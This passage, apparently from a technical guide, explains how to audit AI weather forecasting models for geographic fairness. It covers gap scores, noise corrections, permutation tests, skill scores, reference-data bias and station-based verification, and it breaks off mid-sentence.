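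Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95% threshold after 972 simulations with artificial variables across Europe. Inside the area, the true error differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average. Outside it, the true error was considerably higher.

The area of applicability depends on how the cross-validation folds are chosen. With clustered data, random folds give a low error that applies only to a small area, while spatial folds give a higher error that applies to a larger one. A score should therefore be reported with its area of applicability.

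The method is much less useful for models that use only coordinates. If training points are evenly spread, every place has one at a similar distance, so nearly the whole globe would count as applicable, including an island whose nearest training points are all at sea. A place that counts as applicable can still have a very high error, so the auditor has to score the strata as well.

### Which test for which question

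| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| What is the average error in this stratum? | A random sample of the stratum, at any distance from the training data |
| What is it if only clustered data exist? | Distance-matched folds or weighted errors |
| How would the model do in a country without training data? | Hold out whole countries, one at a time |
| How fast does the error grow with distance? | Remove training data within larger and larger circles |
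| Where does the score apply? | The area of applicability |

An audit that compares groups should also match distances within each stratum, because matching them over the whole map mostly matches them for the largest strata. If villages are typically 80 km from the nearest training point and towns 10 km, folds that match distances overall could still test the villages at 30 km and make the gap in scores between villages and towns look too small. The auditor should report each stratum's distances with its scores.

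## Scoring the gap between groups: weather forecasts by country, income and land cover

An audit of 231 countries and territories produces 231 error figures for each model, which are hard to compare. A gap score reduces them to one number. Masi and Balestriero used their SAFE package to calculate two such scores for six AI weather models. They found large differences between places, and their tables are detailed enough to show where the scores are misleading.

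### How SAFE scores a forecast

The forecasts come from the *WeatherBench 2* collection. They start every 12 hours throughout 2020, a year none of the models was trained on, and cover the globe on a 1.5° grid. SAFE scores them at 20 lead times, from 12 to 240 hours.

GraphCast and Keisler (named after its developer) are graph neural networks, which pass information between points on a mesh. Pangu-Weather and FuXi are transformers, the type of network used in most language models. Spherical CNN applies the same filters across the whole sphere, and NeuralGCM combines neural networks with a conventional solver for atmospheric physics.

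SAFE scores the temperature at the 850 hPa pressure level, about 1.5 km above sea level, and the geopotential at 500 hPa, which gives the height of that pressure level when divided by the strength of gravity. Neither is the weather that people feel at the ground. In highlands above about 1.5 km, the 850 hPa level is underground, so the temperature at that level is an extrapolation.

The package works in three steps:

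1. Square the difference between the forecast and the ERA5 reconstruction at every grid point and time.
2. Calculate each group's area-weighted RMSE.
3. Condense the groups' RMSEs into a gap score.

The two gap scores are

- largest difference = max RMSE_k − min RMSE_k
- variance = (1/K) Σ_k (RMSE_k − mean RMSE)²

K is the number of groups and RMSE_k is the error in group k. Masi and Balestriero call a model perfectly fair if both scores are zero. They designed these scores because most existing fairness measures apply to yes-or-no outcomes and only two groups. For land and water, the variance adds no information beyond the difference, because with two groups it is always the square of half the difference.

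### The gap grows with lead time

For temperature, the largest difference between any two territories was as follows, in kelvin (a difference of 1 K equals 1 °C):

| Lead time | GraphCast | Keisler | Pangu-Weather | Spherical CNN | FuXi | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 72 hours | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| 120 hours | 1.67 | 2.05 | 1.73 | 1.91 | 1.66 | 1.68 |
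| 168 hours | 2.86 | 3.21 | 3.00 | 3.32 | 2.64 | 2.91 |
| 240 hours | 4.51 | 4.71 | 4.49 | 4.97 | 3.91 | 4.64 |

The gap grew slowly for three days and then much faster. GraphCast's geopotential gap rose from 13 to 1,274 m²/s², equivalent to 1.4 and 130 metres in the height of the pressure level.

Some of this growth is unavoidable, because forecasts everywhere get worse with time. If every territory's error doubled, the largest difference would double and the variance would quadruple, even though the ratios between the territories' errors would stay the same.

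From 132 hours onward, FuXi had the smallest gaps in temperature error by territory, subregion and income, and Masi and Balestriero describe it as the fairest model at these lead times. It is also the most accurate, and gaps between groups tend to be smaller when errors are lower everywhere. According to *FuXi* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, it performs about as well as GraphCast for seven days and has the lowest RMSE after that.

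FuXi also switches to a second network after five days. Between 120 and 132 hours, its territory gap grew by 0.16 K, while GraphCast's grew by 0.26 K. The second network may produce smoother forecasts, which would shrink the gap without modelling the weather any better. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* that training a model to minimise squared error pushes it toward blurry forecasts close to the average outcome.

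Blurring can shrink the RMSE gap between countries even when a model has no skill. Suppose temperature has a standard deviation of 4 K in one country and 1 K in another. If the model produces realistic but wrong weather, its RMSE is √2 times the standard deviation, and the gap is √2 × (4 − 1) ≈ 4.2 K. If it blurs its forecasts so much that it outputs the local average every day, its RMSE equals the standard deviation, and the gap is 3 K.

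### Income: the order reverses within two days

At 12 hours, four of the six models had their highest errors in low-income territories, except that NeuralGCM's geopotential errors were negligibly higher in lower-middle-income territories. By 48 hours, error rose with income for every model, in both temperature and geopotential. GraphCast's gap in temperature error between income classes widened from 0.09 K at 48 hours to 2.06 K at 240 hours.

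The gap score does not show this reversal. NeuralGCM's temperature gap by income was 0.054 K at 12 hours, when errors were high in poor countries, and 0.075 K at 48 hours, when errors were high in rich ones. Readers need to know which group is worst as well as how large the gap is.

Many rich countries are in the mid-latitudes, where the weather varies more, so the later pattern doesn't mean that forecasters neglect them. Large countries also dominate an income class when the score weights errors by area, so Canada and the United States count for much more than Belgium. In an earlier draft, Masi and Balestriero found that Western and Northern Europe, which are rich but small, had the lowest errors of any subregions.

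In *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, Linsenmeier and Shrader found that physics-based temperature forecasts made seven days ahead in high-income countries were, on average, more accurate than those made one day ahead in low-income countries. They attribute this partly to poorer countries having fewer weather stations and weather balloons, and partly to differences in how predictable the weather is.

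SAFE could miss errors of this kind because it uses ERA5 as the truth. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that ERA5 has fewer observations to constrain it in poorly monitored regions, and cite systematic temperature errors in the Ethiopian highlands. All six models learned from ERA5, so a model that reproduces ERA5's mistakes gets a good score. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts during the South Asian monsoon, reports that the models' errors for temperature and wind near the ground were substantially larger when measured against Indian weather stations than against ERA5, and that the difference grew with lead time.

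ERA5 also makes all the forecasts look slightly better than they would be in real use, because the models start from ERA5 data and ERA5's estimate for midnight uses observations made up to nine hours later. According to *WeatherBench 2*, removing most of this advantage changed GraphCast's RMSE by up to 5%.

### The outlier check

The largest difference depends on just two groups, so a few unusual territories could produce it. Masi and Balestriero tested for this with the local outlier factor, a method that flags a value if it is much more isolated than its neighbours. They chose it because the errors were skewed and, at long lead times, fell into two clusters. After they removed the flagged territories, the gaps were slightly smaller but grew with lead time in the same way.

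This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't come from a handful of territories. It doesn't rule out chance, because random noise alone can spread 231 scores widely without producing any outliers. The check also shouldn't be a routine step in calculating a gap. The earlier draft, which used a simpler outlier filter, warns that an auditor should not remove badly served places from the results, because finding them is the purpose of the audit.

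### A gap of zero can be a crossing point

The gap between GraphCast's temperature errors over land and water was 0.109 K at 96 hours, 0.0014 K at 168 hours and 0.124 K at 240 hours. The error was lower over land at first but grew faster there, so the two error curves crossed at about 168 hours. The gap is always near zero at a crossing, so the small value at 168 hours does not mean the model had become fair.

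The curves of other models crossed at different times, so the model with the smallest land-water gap kept changing:

| Lead time | Smallest gap | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 156 hours | 0.0024 K | Keisler |
| 168 hours | 0.0014 K | GraphCast |
| 180 hours | 0.0007 K | FuXi |
| 192 hours | 0.0059 K | NeuralGCM |
| 204 hours | 0.0147 K | Spherical CNN |

An auditor who tested only one of these lead times could name any of five models as the fairest, depending on which they chose. These figures also contradict Masi and Balestriero's statement that FuXi is the fairest model across all types of group at lead times of about a week or more.

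Keeping the sign of the difference shows which group has the larger error. Land error minus water error was −0.109 K at 96 hours and +0.124 K at 240 hours, so the larger error shifted from water to land between those lead times. With more than two groups, the auditor can plot each group's error against lead time.

At 168 hours, GraphCast's errors over land and water were almost identical, but its errors in the best and worst territories still differed by 2.86 K.

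### Chance gaps among many groups

Suppose a model is equally accurate everywhere, but each group's measured error has some random noise with the same standard error. The largest difference between groups will still be above zero, and it grows with the number of groups. For independent, normally distributed noise, it averages

- 1.1 standard errors with 2 groups;
- 2.1 with 4 groups;
- 3.9 with 23 groups;
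- 5.6 with 231 groups.

If every group's score had a standard error of 0.1 K and no real gap existed, land and water would still typically differ by 0.11 K, and the best and worst of 231 territories by 0.56 K. In practice, these two gaps would differ more, because scores for small territories are usually noisier than scores for all land or all water.

An ordinary two-group test doesn't solve this if the auditor picks the best and worst territories after seeing the results. The standard error of a difference between two groups is √2 times that of one group, so a typical chance difference of 5.6 single-group standard errors equals 5.6 / √2 ≈ 4.0 standard errors of the difference. The test would assign that a probability of less than one in 10,000, even though chance normally produces a gap that large between the best and worst territories.

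Masi and Balestriero give no standard errors, but a rough estimate suggests that their largest gaps are real. If errors are normally distributed, the standard error of an RMSE is about RMSE / √(2n), where n is the number of independent forecasts. Weather patterns last for days, so suppose the year provides only 100 independent forecasts, and that every territory has an RMSE of 5 K at ten days. Then

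standard error ≈ 5 / √200 ≈ 0.35 K

and chance would produce a largest difference of about 5.6 × 0.35 ≈ 2.0 K. GraphCast's was 4.51 K.

The ranking of models is less certain. At 72 hours, NeuralGCM had the smallest territory gap, but GraphCast's was only 0.011 K larger.

### Correcting the variance

Noise inflates the variance too. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six scores that summarise differences between groups, including the largest difference, the ratio of highest to lowest and the variance. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, and all six scores overestimated the true differences. The overestimate grew with the number of groups because each group had fewer people.

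The variance has the advantage of a simple correction:

corrected variance = measured variance − average squared standard error

If the result is negative, the auditor reports zero. For GraphCast's territory scores at 240 hours, with the rough standard error of 0.35 K from above, the correction gives 2.02 − 0.12 = 1.90 K². The square root is about 1.4 K with or without the correction, which is how far a typical territory's error differs from the average. For groups with few test points, the correction can remove most of the apparent gap.

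Confidence intervals need a further correction. A bootstrap works well for the difference between two groups chosen in advance, but it inflates the variance between groups again because each resample adds a second layer of noise to every group. Lum and colleagues tested this with 100 groups of 50 people, all with the same true accuracy. In 1,000 runs, the 95% bootstrap intervals never included the true variance of zero, even with the simple correction. With both layers of noise subtracted, they included it in 99.7% of runs. When the groups' true accuracies differed, the intervals included the true variance in 15% of runs without correction, 68% with the simple correction and 95% with the double one.

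They also tried this on an income classifier with US census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in how often the model identified high earners, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

### A permutation test

A permutation test estimates how often a gap as large as the observed one would appear if group labels were unrelated to error. The auditor shuffles the labels many times and recalculates the gap after each shuffle.

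DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, show that the plain version can fail when one group's errors vary more than the other's. Suppose an auditor has 100 island points whose errors have a standard deviation of 5, and 900 mainland points with a standard deviation of 1. The average error is the same in both groups. The true standard error of the difference is

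√(25/100 + 1/900) ≈ 0.50

Shuffling mixes the two groups, so both end up with a variance of about 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.4. The standard error among the shuffled gaps is only √(3.4/100 + 3.4/900) ≈ 0.19. A test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore have a rate of about 45%. Dividing each gap by its estimated standard error before comparing it with the shuffled ones corrects this.

An auditor can adapt this test to many groups and to weather that persists for days:

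1. Divide the year into blocks, such as 26 blocks of two weeks, and calculate each group's mean squared error in each block.
2. For every pair of groups, average the difference over the blocks and divide it by its standard error, estimated from how much the difference varies between blocks. Keep the largest result, ignoring signs.
3. Within each block, randomly reassign the errors among the groups, then repeat step 2.
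4. Do this 9,999 times. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles whose result is at least as large as the real one, divided by 10,000.

Each shuffle has as many groups as the real data, and the auditor records the largest difference between groups in each one, so the test accounts for the number of groups. With two groups and six blocks, the auditor can do the calculation by hand, because there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to swap the labels. If land has a higher error than water in all six blocks, only two of those ways, swapping in no block and swapping in every block, give a difference as large, so p = 2/64 ≈ 0.03.

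DiCiccio and colleagues prove their result for two separate samples. The adapted test is approximate with 231 territories, partly because neighbouring countries share weather. An auditor should first run the test on simulated errors with no gap between groups and check that it raises false alarms about 5% of the time.

To compare the gaps of two models, the auditor can instead keep the territories fixed and randomly swap the models' errors within each block. This would test whether NeuralGCM's lead of 0.011 K could be due to chance.

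### Levelling down

Even a precisely measured gap can reward the wrong model. Consider three models with these errors in four groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Largest difference | Ratio | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.140 |
| Model B | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.007 |
| Model C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.200 |

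Every group is best off with model C and worst off with model B. All three gap scores rank the models in the opposite order.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this problem levelling down, where a system becomes more equal by getting worse for the groups it served well. They argue that it is common in machine learning because most fairness measures capture only differences between groups. They accept that helping one group may require some loss for another, but they object to losses that help nobody.

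In SAFE's results, the gap in temperature forecast accuracy between land and water was smaller for Keisler's model than for GraphCast at every lead time from 12 to 156 hours. But GraphCast, a larger, later model that extends Keisler's approach, beats ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on many measures, while Keisler's only matches some weather services' models. A user who chose the model with the smaller gap would probably get worse forecasts over both land and water.

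Masi and Balestriero themselves disregard the gap in this comparison. They argue that accuracy over land matters most because people live there, and prefer FuXi for its low error on land. This is sensible, and the same reasoning applies to countries, because a person in Chad benefits from a lower error in Chad regardless of the error in France.

### Alternatives to the largest difference

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard that every group must meet. For a forecast, this would be a maximum error based on what users need. With a limit of 1.8, model C passes in all four groups, model A fails in one, and model B fails in all of them. A single limit is harder to meet where the weather varies more, so the auditor may need different limits for different climates.

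A related option is to report only the error of the group with the highest error. Making forecasts worse for other groups can't improve this score, but the score leaves out their errors. It also tends to be too high because of chance. Among 231 groups with the same true error, the highest measured error is on average about 2.8 standard errors above the true value.

Ratios have no units, so they can be compared between temperature and geopotential, and they stay the same when all errors double. They become unstable when the lowest error is close to zero. In Cai and Balestriero's land-or-sea audit, losses of 0.795 in Spain and 0.001 in Honduras give a ratio of 795. If Honduras's loss were 0.002, the ratio would halve, although the difference between the two losses would barely change.

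Error may also be lowest where there is little to predict. Low errors in dry areas can make a rainfall model look better than it is, so *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) scores African forecasts separately for wet and dry areas. It also scores them by four elevation bands, since coarse models have trouble with rain over mountains.

Another option is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the group errors. For equally noisy groups, it stays at about 2.6 standard errors regardless of the number of groups. But with 231 territories, it doesn't reflect how large the errors are in the 23 worst, which may include the small islands that prompted the audit.

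Some researchers instead count the places where a new model beats an old one. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues divide the share of improved grid points in a group by the share in the whole region. If ECMWF's AI model is better at 70% of all points but only 63% of urban ones, the score is 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.9. Olivetti and Messori (2025), in *Whose weather is it?*, use a similar measure and also test whether income and population density predict improvement after allowing for factors such as latitude and elevation. They found that the AI model improved forecasts across most regions, but most often in densely populated, high-income areas.

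This is compatible with SAFE's finding that errors are higher in rich countries, because a place can have a high error and still have gained the most from AI. However, a count of improved places treats an improvement of 0.01 K the same as one of 1 K.

Measuring the size of the improvement avoids this problem. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) tested newer models on extreme heat and found that they beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts in every region. WeatherNext 2 had 31–32% less error over Asia, while the gains were smallest over Africa and the southern mid-latitudes.

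### What to report

No single score avoids all these problems, so an audit should publish the following for each model, quantity and lead time:

| Entry | Problem it reveals or prevents |
|---|---|
| The number of groups, and of independent test cases in each | Chance gaps from many small groups |
| Every group's error, with an interval | Levelling down, and failures hidden by percentiles |
| The names of the best and worst groups | Reversals, as with income |
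| Signed differences between pairs chosen in advance | Near-zero gaps where error curves cross |
| The largest difference, the value expected from chance, and a p-value | Mistaking noise for a gap |
| The square root of the corrected variance | A summary that depends on only two groups |
| The worst group's error, and which groups exceed a limit set in advance | Small gaps between uniformly bad scores |
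| The reference data, and a comparison with station readings where possible | Errors that the model shares with its reference |

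## Telling a harder place from a worse-served one

The SAFE audit by Masi and Balestriero found that AI weather models forecasting about two days ahead or more have larger temperature errors over rich countries than over poor ones. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* reports that physics-based forecasts are more accurate in rich countries. Both results could be right if the two studies measured accuracy differently. An error of 2 °C is small where temperatures swing by 10 °C within a week, and large where they hardly change. An auditor therefore needs to separate how hard a place is to predict from how well a model predicts it.

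### Why raw errors are small in the tropics

Many high-income countries lie at middle latitudes, where large weather systems bring warm and cold air in turn. Near the equator, temperature and pressure usually vary much less from day to day. The error of a forecast grows with the number of days ahead, toward a limit set by how much the local weather varies. Ten days ahead, the error will usually be larger in Canada than in Uganda, whichever model makes the forecast.

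ForecastWatch, a company that checks weather forecasts, found this pattern worldwide in data for 2022. Forecasts were better overall in the tropics, but they improved least there on the assumption that the weather would stay the same. They improved on it most in a strip from the US Midwest to New England and southeastern Canada, which has some of the most changeable weather in the world.

*Where Is Weather Predictable and Which Models Get It Right?* (Puthiyaveettil, Beck and Ma, 2026) compared AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, with three physics-based models. It mapped the correlation between actual daily values and forecasts made three days ahead. For temperature, the correlation was highest at middle and high latitudes, so forecasts follow rises and falls in temperature best in many of the regions where SAFE found large errors. For rain, it was much lower in the tropics than elsewhere. How hard a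 place is to forecast can therefore depend on the quantity being forecast.

This is good evidence that variability explains much of the income pattern. A direct test would divide the error in each income class by the variability there, which Masi and Balestriero did not report. Variability doesn't explain why most models did worst in low-income territories at 12 hours. Fast-growing tropical storms and poor starting data are more likely causes.

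### Skill scores

A skill score is the share of a simple baseline's error that a model removes:

skill = 1 − model error / baseline error

A perfect model has a skill score of 1, one that matches the baseline has a score of 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative score. Two common baselines are climatology, which is the long-run average for a place and time of year, and persistence, which assumes that the latest conditions will continue.

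Here is an invented example with two places:

| | Model error | Baseline error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place A | 3 | 6 | 1 − 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Place B | 1 | 1.2 | 1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 0.17 |

The model's error at B is a third of its error at A, but its skill is higher at A, where it removes half of the baseline's error, compared with a sixth at B. If the model had the same skill at B as at A, its error at B would be 0.6. Some studies compute skill from squared errors, which would give 0.75 at A and 0.31 at B, so an audit should state which version it uses.

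The choice of baseline matters too. Suppose departures from the seasonal average have a standard deviation of σ, and the departures on the starting day and the forecast day have a correlation of ρ. Then

- RMSE of climatology = σ
- RMSE of persistence = σ · √(2(1 − ρ))

Persistence is harder to beat than climatology when ρ is above 0.5, which is common at short range. With σ = 4 °C and ρ = 0.8, persistence has an RMSE of 2.5 °C. A model with an RMSE of 2 °C then has a skill of 0.21 against persistence but 0.50 against climatology. A week ahead, ρ might be 0.1, and persistence would have an RMSE of 5.4 °C, worse than climatology. Using the better baseline at each place and lead time avoids giving a model credit for beating a poor one.

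The baseline can also be an existing forecasting system. A forecast with skill against climatology is worth having, but switching to it helps only if it beats the current system.

### When the baseline misleads

Skill scores become unstable where there is little to predict. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) tested an AI system that forecasts weeks ahead and found significantly better rain forecasts than ECMWF's physics-based model in parts of the tropics, particularly in Asia. But it warns that several of these regions normally get very little rain, which can inflate relative skill. If the baseline's error is 0.02 mm and the model's is 0.01 mm, the skill is 0.5, even though the difference is too small to matter in practice. To limit this, an auditor can average the errors over a whole stratum before calculating skill, and report the baseline error next to the score.

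A baseline can also be poor because the local records are poor. If the auditor estimates the seasonal average from n independent years, the RMSE of climatology is about

σ · √(1 + 1/n)

A baseline that always predicts the recorded average has an RMSE of 1.02σ with 30 years of records and 1.10σ with five. A model with an RMSE of 0.8σ would have a skill of 0.21 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, without being any more accurate. Systematic errors in the records can inflate skill more. If the recorded average is wrong by a full σ, perhaps because the station moved from a hill to a valley, the same model gets a skill of 0.43, so a badly recorded place can look well served.

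Errors in the measurements used for testing have the opposite effect. Suppose the true errors are 1 °C for the model and 2 °C for the baseline, so the skill is 0.5. Independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C raise the apparent errors to √2 ≈ 1.4 °C and √5 ≈ 2.2 °C, and the skill falls to 0.37. An auditor therefore can't assume that poor records bias skill in the same direction everywhere.

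### Is the atmosphere or the forecast at fault?

Low skill at B could mean that the weather there leaves little to predict, or that the model misses what is predictable.

In *Mid-Latitude Versus Tropical Scales of Predictability and Their Implications for Forecasting*, Keane, Parker and colleagues (2025) compared rain forecasts for tropical Africa and Europe to look for natural limits on predictability. Rotating systems thousands of kilometres wide dominate weather at middle latitudes, and models can predict them for a week or more. Much tropical rain comes from storms tens of kilometres wide that develop within hours.

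They used the fractions skill score, which gives credit for putting rain in roughly the right area:

FSS = 1 − Σ(F − O)² / (ΣF² + ΣO²)

In a square around each location, F is the share of points where the forecast rain exceeds a threshold, and O is the same share for observed rain. The threshold is a percentile of each location's rainfall, so the test is comparable between wet and dry places.

Forecasts did better at middle latitudes for the first five to seven days, and in the tropics after that. GraphCast and FuXi showed the same pattern as the physics-based systems. Keane and colleagues take this as a sign that the atmosphere causes the pattern. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because all the systems depend on the same sparse tropical observations for their starting conditions.

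Two older results support their view. Forecast skill at northern middle latitudes is lower in summer, when storms matter more, than in winter, although wealth and the number of observations hardly change between seasons. Adding observations from a field campaign in West Africa to ECMWF's system improved the starting conditions, but the effect on the forecast disappeared after 24 hours. The second result partly reflects faults in ECMWF's model, so a better model might have made more use of the data.

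Comparing several systems at the same place gives clearer evidence of poor service, because they all forecast the same weather. Puthiyaveettil and colleagues found that AIFS forecasts made three days ahead explained 232% more of the variation in daily tropical rain than those from GEFS, an American physics-based system. GEFS was therefore far below what was achievable.

Satellite data can also make up for missing ground instruments. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) presents Global MetNet, which predicts rain up to 12 hours ahead. The study scored forecasts by dividing hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. For most lead times and rain rates, Global MetNet scored higher in the tropics and the Global South than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, scored in the mid-latitudes and the Global North. Much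 of HRES's weaker performance in the tropics was therefore avoidable, at least at this short range.

*FuXi Weather* (2024) reports an even larger difference. Its AI system, also called FuXi Weather, kept useful skill over central Africa for ten days, compared with about two for HRES. Skill counts as useful when forecast and actual departures from climatology have a correlation above 0.6. I would want this confirmed with weather stations, because the result depends heavily on what the test uses as truth in a region with so few observations.

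### A reference with uneven quality

Most audits of AI forecasts use ERA5 as the truth, although it is based on fewer observations in poorly monitored regions. The differences in quality are easy to overlook because ERA5 has a value in every grid cell.

Models that learned from ERA5 can also reproduce its errors. Suppose ERA5 is 1.5 °C too cold over a mountain region. A model that learns this error has no measured error there, while a model that predicts the true temperature has a measured error of 1.5 °C. The audit would rank the two models in the wrong order, and the region would look well served.

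One remedy is to group places by how many observations go into the reference. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues plan to do this for AIFS. They suspect that its advantage on low-lying northern land is partly due to more observations there. Another remedy is to test forecasts against local instruments.

### Checks against weather stations

In *MAUSAM*, Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri compared seven AI models with 458 Indian weather stations. Average errors in temperature and wind near the ground were 15–45% larger against the stations than against ERA5, and about twice as large 15 days ahead. Most of the models had their smallest errors against ERA5, which they were trained on. Aurora, which was trained on a wider mix of data that included HRES, had its smallest errors against HRES.

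Some of the extra error comes from the comparison rather than the models, because a station measures one point while these forecasts describe cells about 25 km wide. To find a geographic performance gap, an auditor would need to repeat the comparison in a well-observed region and see whether the extra error was smaller there.

Some failures are large enough to matter anyway. During the Delhi heatwave of May 2022, AIFS forecasts were 5 °C too low at the hottest time of day because their six-hour steps missed the afternoon peak.

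The rain results show why local records need checking too. ERA5 takes in no Indian rainfall data, and the models' forecasts were closer to ERA5 than to Indian rain gauges. Compared with the gauges, the models predicted light rain too often and moderate to heavy rain too rarely. Over the whole monsoon season they predicted slightly too much rain, but Gupta and colleagues think the gauges may have recorded too little because of wind, splashing and limited coverage.

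Ciira wa Maina's team ran GraphCast and compared its output with data from more than 100 weather stations in Africa. Errors in both rain and temperature were about twice those typical for Europe, as Russo (2026) reports for the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Since temperatures vary less in much of Africa than in Europe, the difference in skill may be even larger. The comparison with typical European errors is rough, but its result is the opposite of SAFE's at longer lead times. SAFE scored temperatures about 1.5 km above sea level against ERA5, so it could easily miss a problem at the ground.

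*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared AIFS with IFS, ECMWF's physics-based system, at weather stations worldwide. Without correction, IFS performed better in the tropics and at higher latitudes in both hemispheres, at every lead time. After statistical correction with past observations, AIFS performed better in the tropics at every lead time, but with one of the two correction methods, IFS still performed clearly better in the northern extratropics. Some of AIFS's disadvantage at tropical stations therefore came from errors that local records can help remove. For one-day forecasts, though, the difference between the corrected systems was statistically significant at only about a quarter of stations.

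Tests against weather stations have their own coverage bias. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023) found fewer good ground stations in the Global South and the Asia-Pacific region. A plain average over the world's stations mostly reflects places with many stations, so an auditor should score each region separately.

A model can score well across a region and still forecast dangerous weather poorly. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) used a rain score that accounts for each station's climate. The new version of AIFS beat the previous one and IFS in all three main regions. Yet it predicted more than 10 mm of rain too rarely, and it was worse than IFS at identifying such days.

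### Rain over Africa, by dryness and height

In September 2026, Shruti Nath and colleagues published the most detailed of these checks, *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*. They compared GraphCast and two newer Google DeepMind models, GenCast and FGN, with ECMWF's physics-based system. Africa has few rain gauges and the number is falling, so they used three datasets that combine gauge and satellite measurements (IMERG, RFEv2 and CHIRPS) and kept the results for each separate.

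The team first used past forecasts and rainfall to turn every model's output into probabilities, so that each model got the same correction. They then calculated a score for how far these probabilities were from the observed rain and subtracted climatology's score, calculated the same way. An area counted as wet in a given month if it averaged at least 1 mm of rain a day.

| Dataset | AI lead over the physics-based system in wet areas | Result in dry areas |
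|---|---|---|
| IMERG | About 0.007 mm per hour | Almost no difference between models |
| RFEv2 | About 0.0035 mm per hour | Almost no difference between models |
| CHIRPS | About 0.0035 mm per hour | Every model worse than climatology |

The AI models' advantage in wet areas is credible because it appears in all three datasets. The poor result against CHIRPS in dry areas may be due to a flaw in CHIRPS, which records no rain wherever the long-run average is zero, so a model that confidently predicts none scores well. GraphCast, the only one of the models that makes a single forecast instead of a range, came closest to climatology there. But weather models also tend to produce too much drizzle, which could explain the poor result instead, and only station data could show which explanation is right.

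The ranking also changed with elevation. The AI models' lead in wet areas mostly shrank as elevation increased, and above 2,000 metres there was little reliable difference. In dry areas above 2,000 metres, the physics-based system did better on two of the three datasets. The physics-based system's grid cells are now about 9 km wide, compared with about 25 km for the AI models, so it can represent mountains in more detail.

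Where differences were statistically significant, GraphCast and FGN typically had about 5% less error than the physics-based system. On IMERG, the improvement was only 3–5% in the Congo Basin, compared with 7–10% in eastern and southern Africa in two of the three seasons. Nath and colleagues suggest that sparse observations in the Congo Basin limit how far any model can improve. If they are right, governments could fix part of the difficulty by paying for more instruments.

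### Equal error or equal skill?

Masi and Balestriero's standard is equal error in every group. The main argument for it is that people bear the consequences of an error whatever its cause. A farmer who loses seedlings to an unexpected dry spell is not helped by knowing that tropical rain is hard to predict. Adjusting for difficulty can also excuse neglect, because a region without weather stations will look naturally unpredictable.

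The argument against it is that nature makes some places harder. If a model has already reached the limit in a changeable climate, the only way to equalise errors is to level down. The alternative is to ask for equal skill relative to what is achievable:

share achieved = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

Suppose the lowest achievable errors are 2 at place A and 0.9 at place B. The model then achieves (6 − 3) / (6 − 2) = 75% of the possible improvement at A, and (1.2 − 1) / (1.2 − 0.9) ≈ 67% at B. It serves the two places about equally well, despite skill scores of 0.50 and 0.17. But if an error of 0.4 were achievable at B, the model would achieve only 25% of the possible improvement there, and would serve B badly.

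Nobody knows the lowest achievable error exactly. One estimate is the error of the best existing system at each place, though all systems may be poor in a neglected region. Researchers can also run a weather model twice from almost identical starting conditions and measure how quickly the two runs separate. This estimates the limit set by chaos, provided the model behaves like the real atmosphere. An auditor could calculate the share with both estimates and see whether the conclusion changes.

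In *Whose weather is it?*, Olivetti and Messori instead judge fairness by which places gain from a new model, after adjusting for factors such as latitude. But in the tropics, rain is harder to predict and observations are fewer, so adjusting for latitude can remove the effect of poor service along with that of difficulty. Reporting the results both with and without the adjustment is safer.

Which standard to use depends on the decision. A health agency that issues heat warnings at 40 °C needs to know the error in degrees at local stations and how often forecasts miss that threshold, because a forecast with high skill can still have an error too large to act on. A weather service choosing between two models needs to know their skill relative to its current system, after local correction. A funder deciding where to install instruments most needs to know the gap between current and achievable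 error and the number of people affected.

If daily forecasts for a place are already nearly as accurate as they can be, a different kind of forecast may help more. East Africa's October–December rains depend strongly on ocean conditions months earlier, so seasonal forecasts there can be useful even though individual storms remain hard to predict.

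## Finding clustered errors without fixed groups

An audit that scores countries, islands or income classes can miss a badly served area that doesn't match any of those groups. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% across two countries, except in a river basin on their border, where the rate is 40%. If each country has 1,000 test points and 50 of them are in the basin, each country's error rate is

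(50 × 0.40 + 950 × 0.05) / 1,000 ≈ 6.8%

Neither figure would raise concern, so an auditor has to search the errors for clusters to find the basin. Scan statistics can identify particular areas where errors cluster, while the other measures below summarise in one number how strongly errors cluster.

### Scanning the map for bad areas

Epidemiologists use scan statistics to find hotspots of disease. Sacharidis and colleagues applied one to fairness in *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (2023). As Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, they searched for regions where a classifier gave positive outcomes unusually often or unusually rarely. That search needs no correct answers, because it compares only the outcomes. To search for errors instead, an auditor can mark each test point as right or wrong and then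 do the following:

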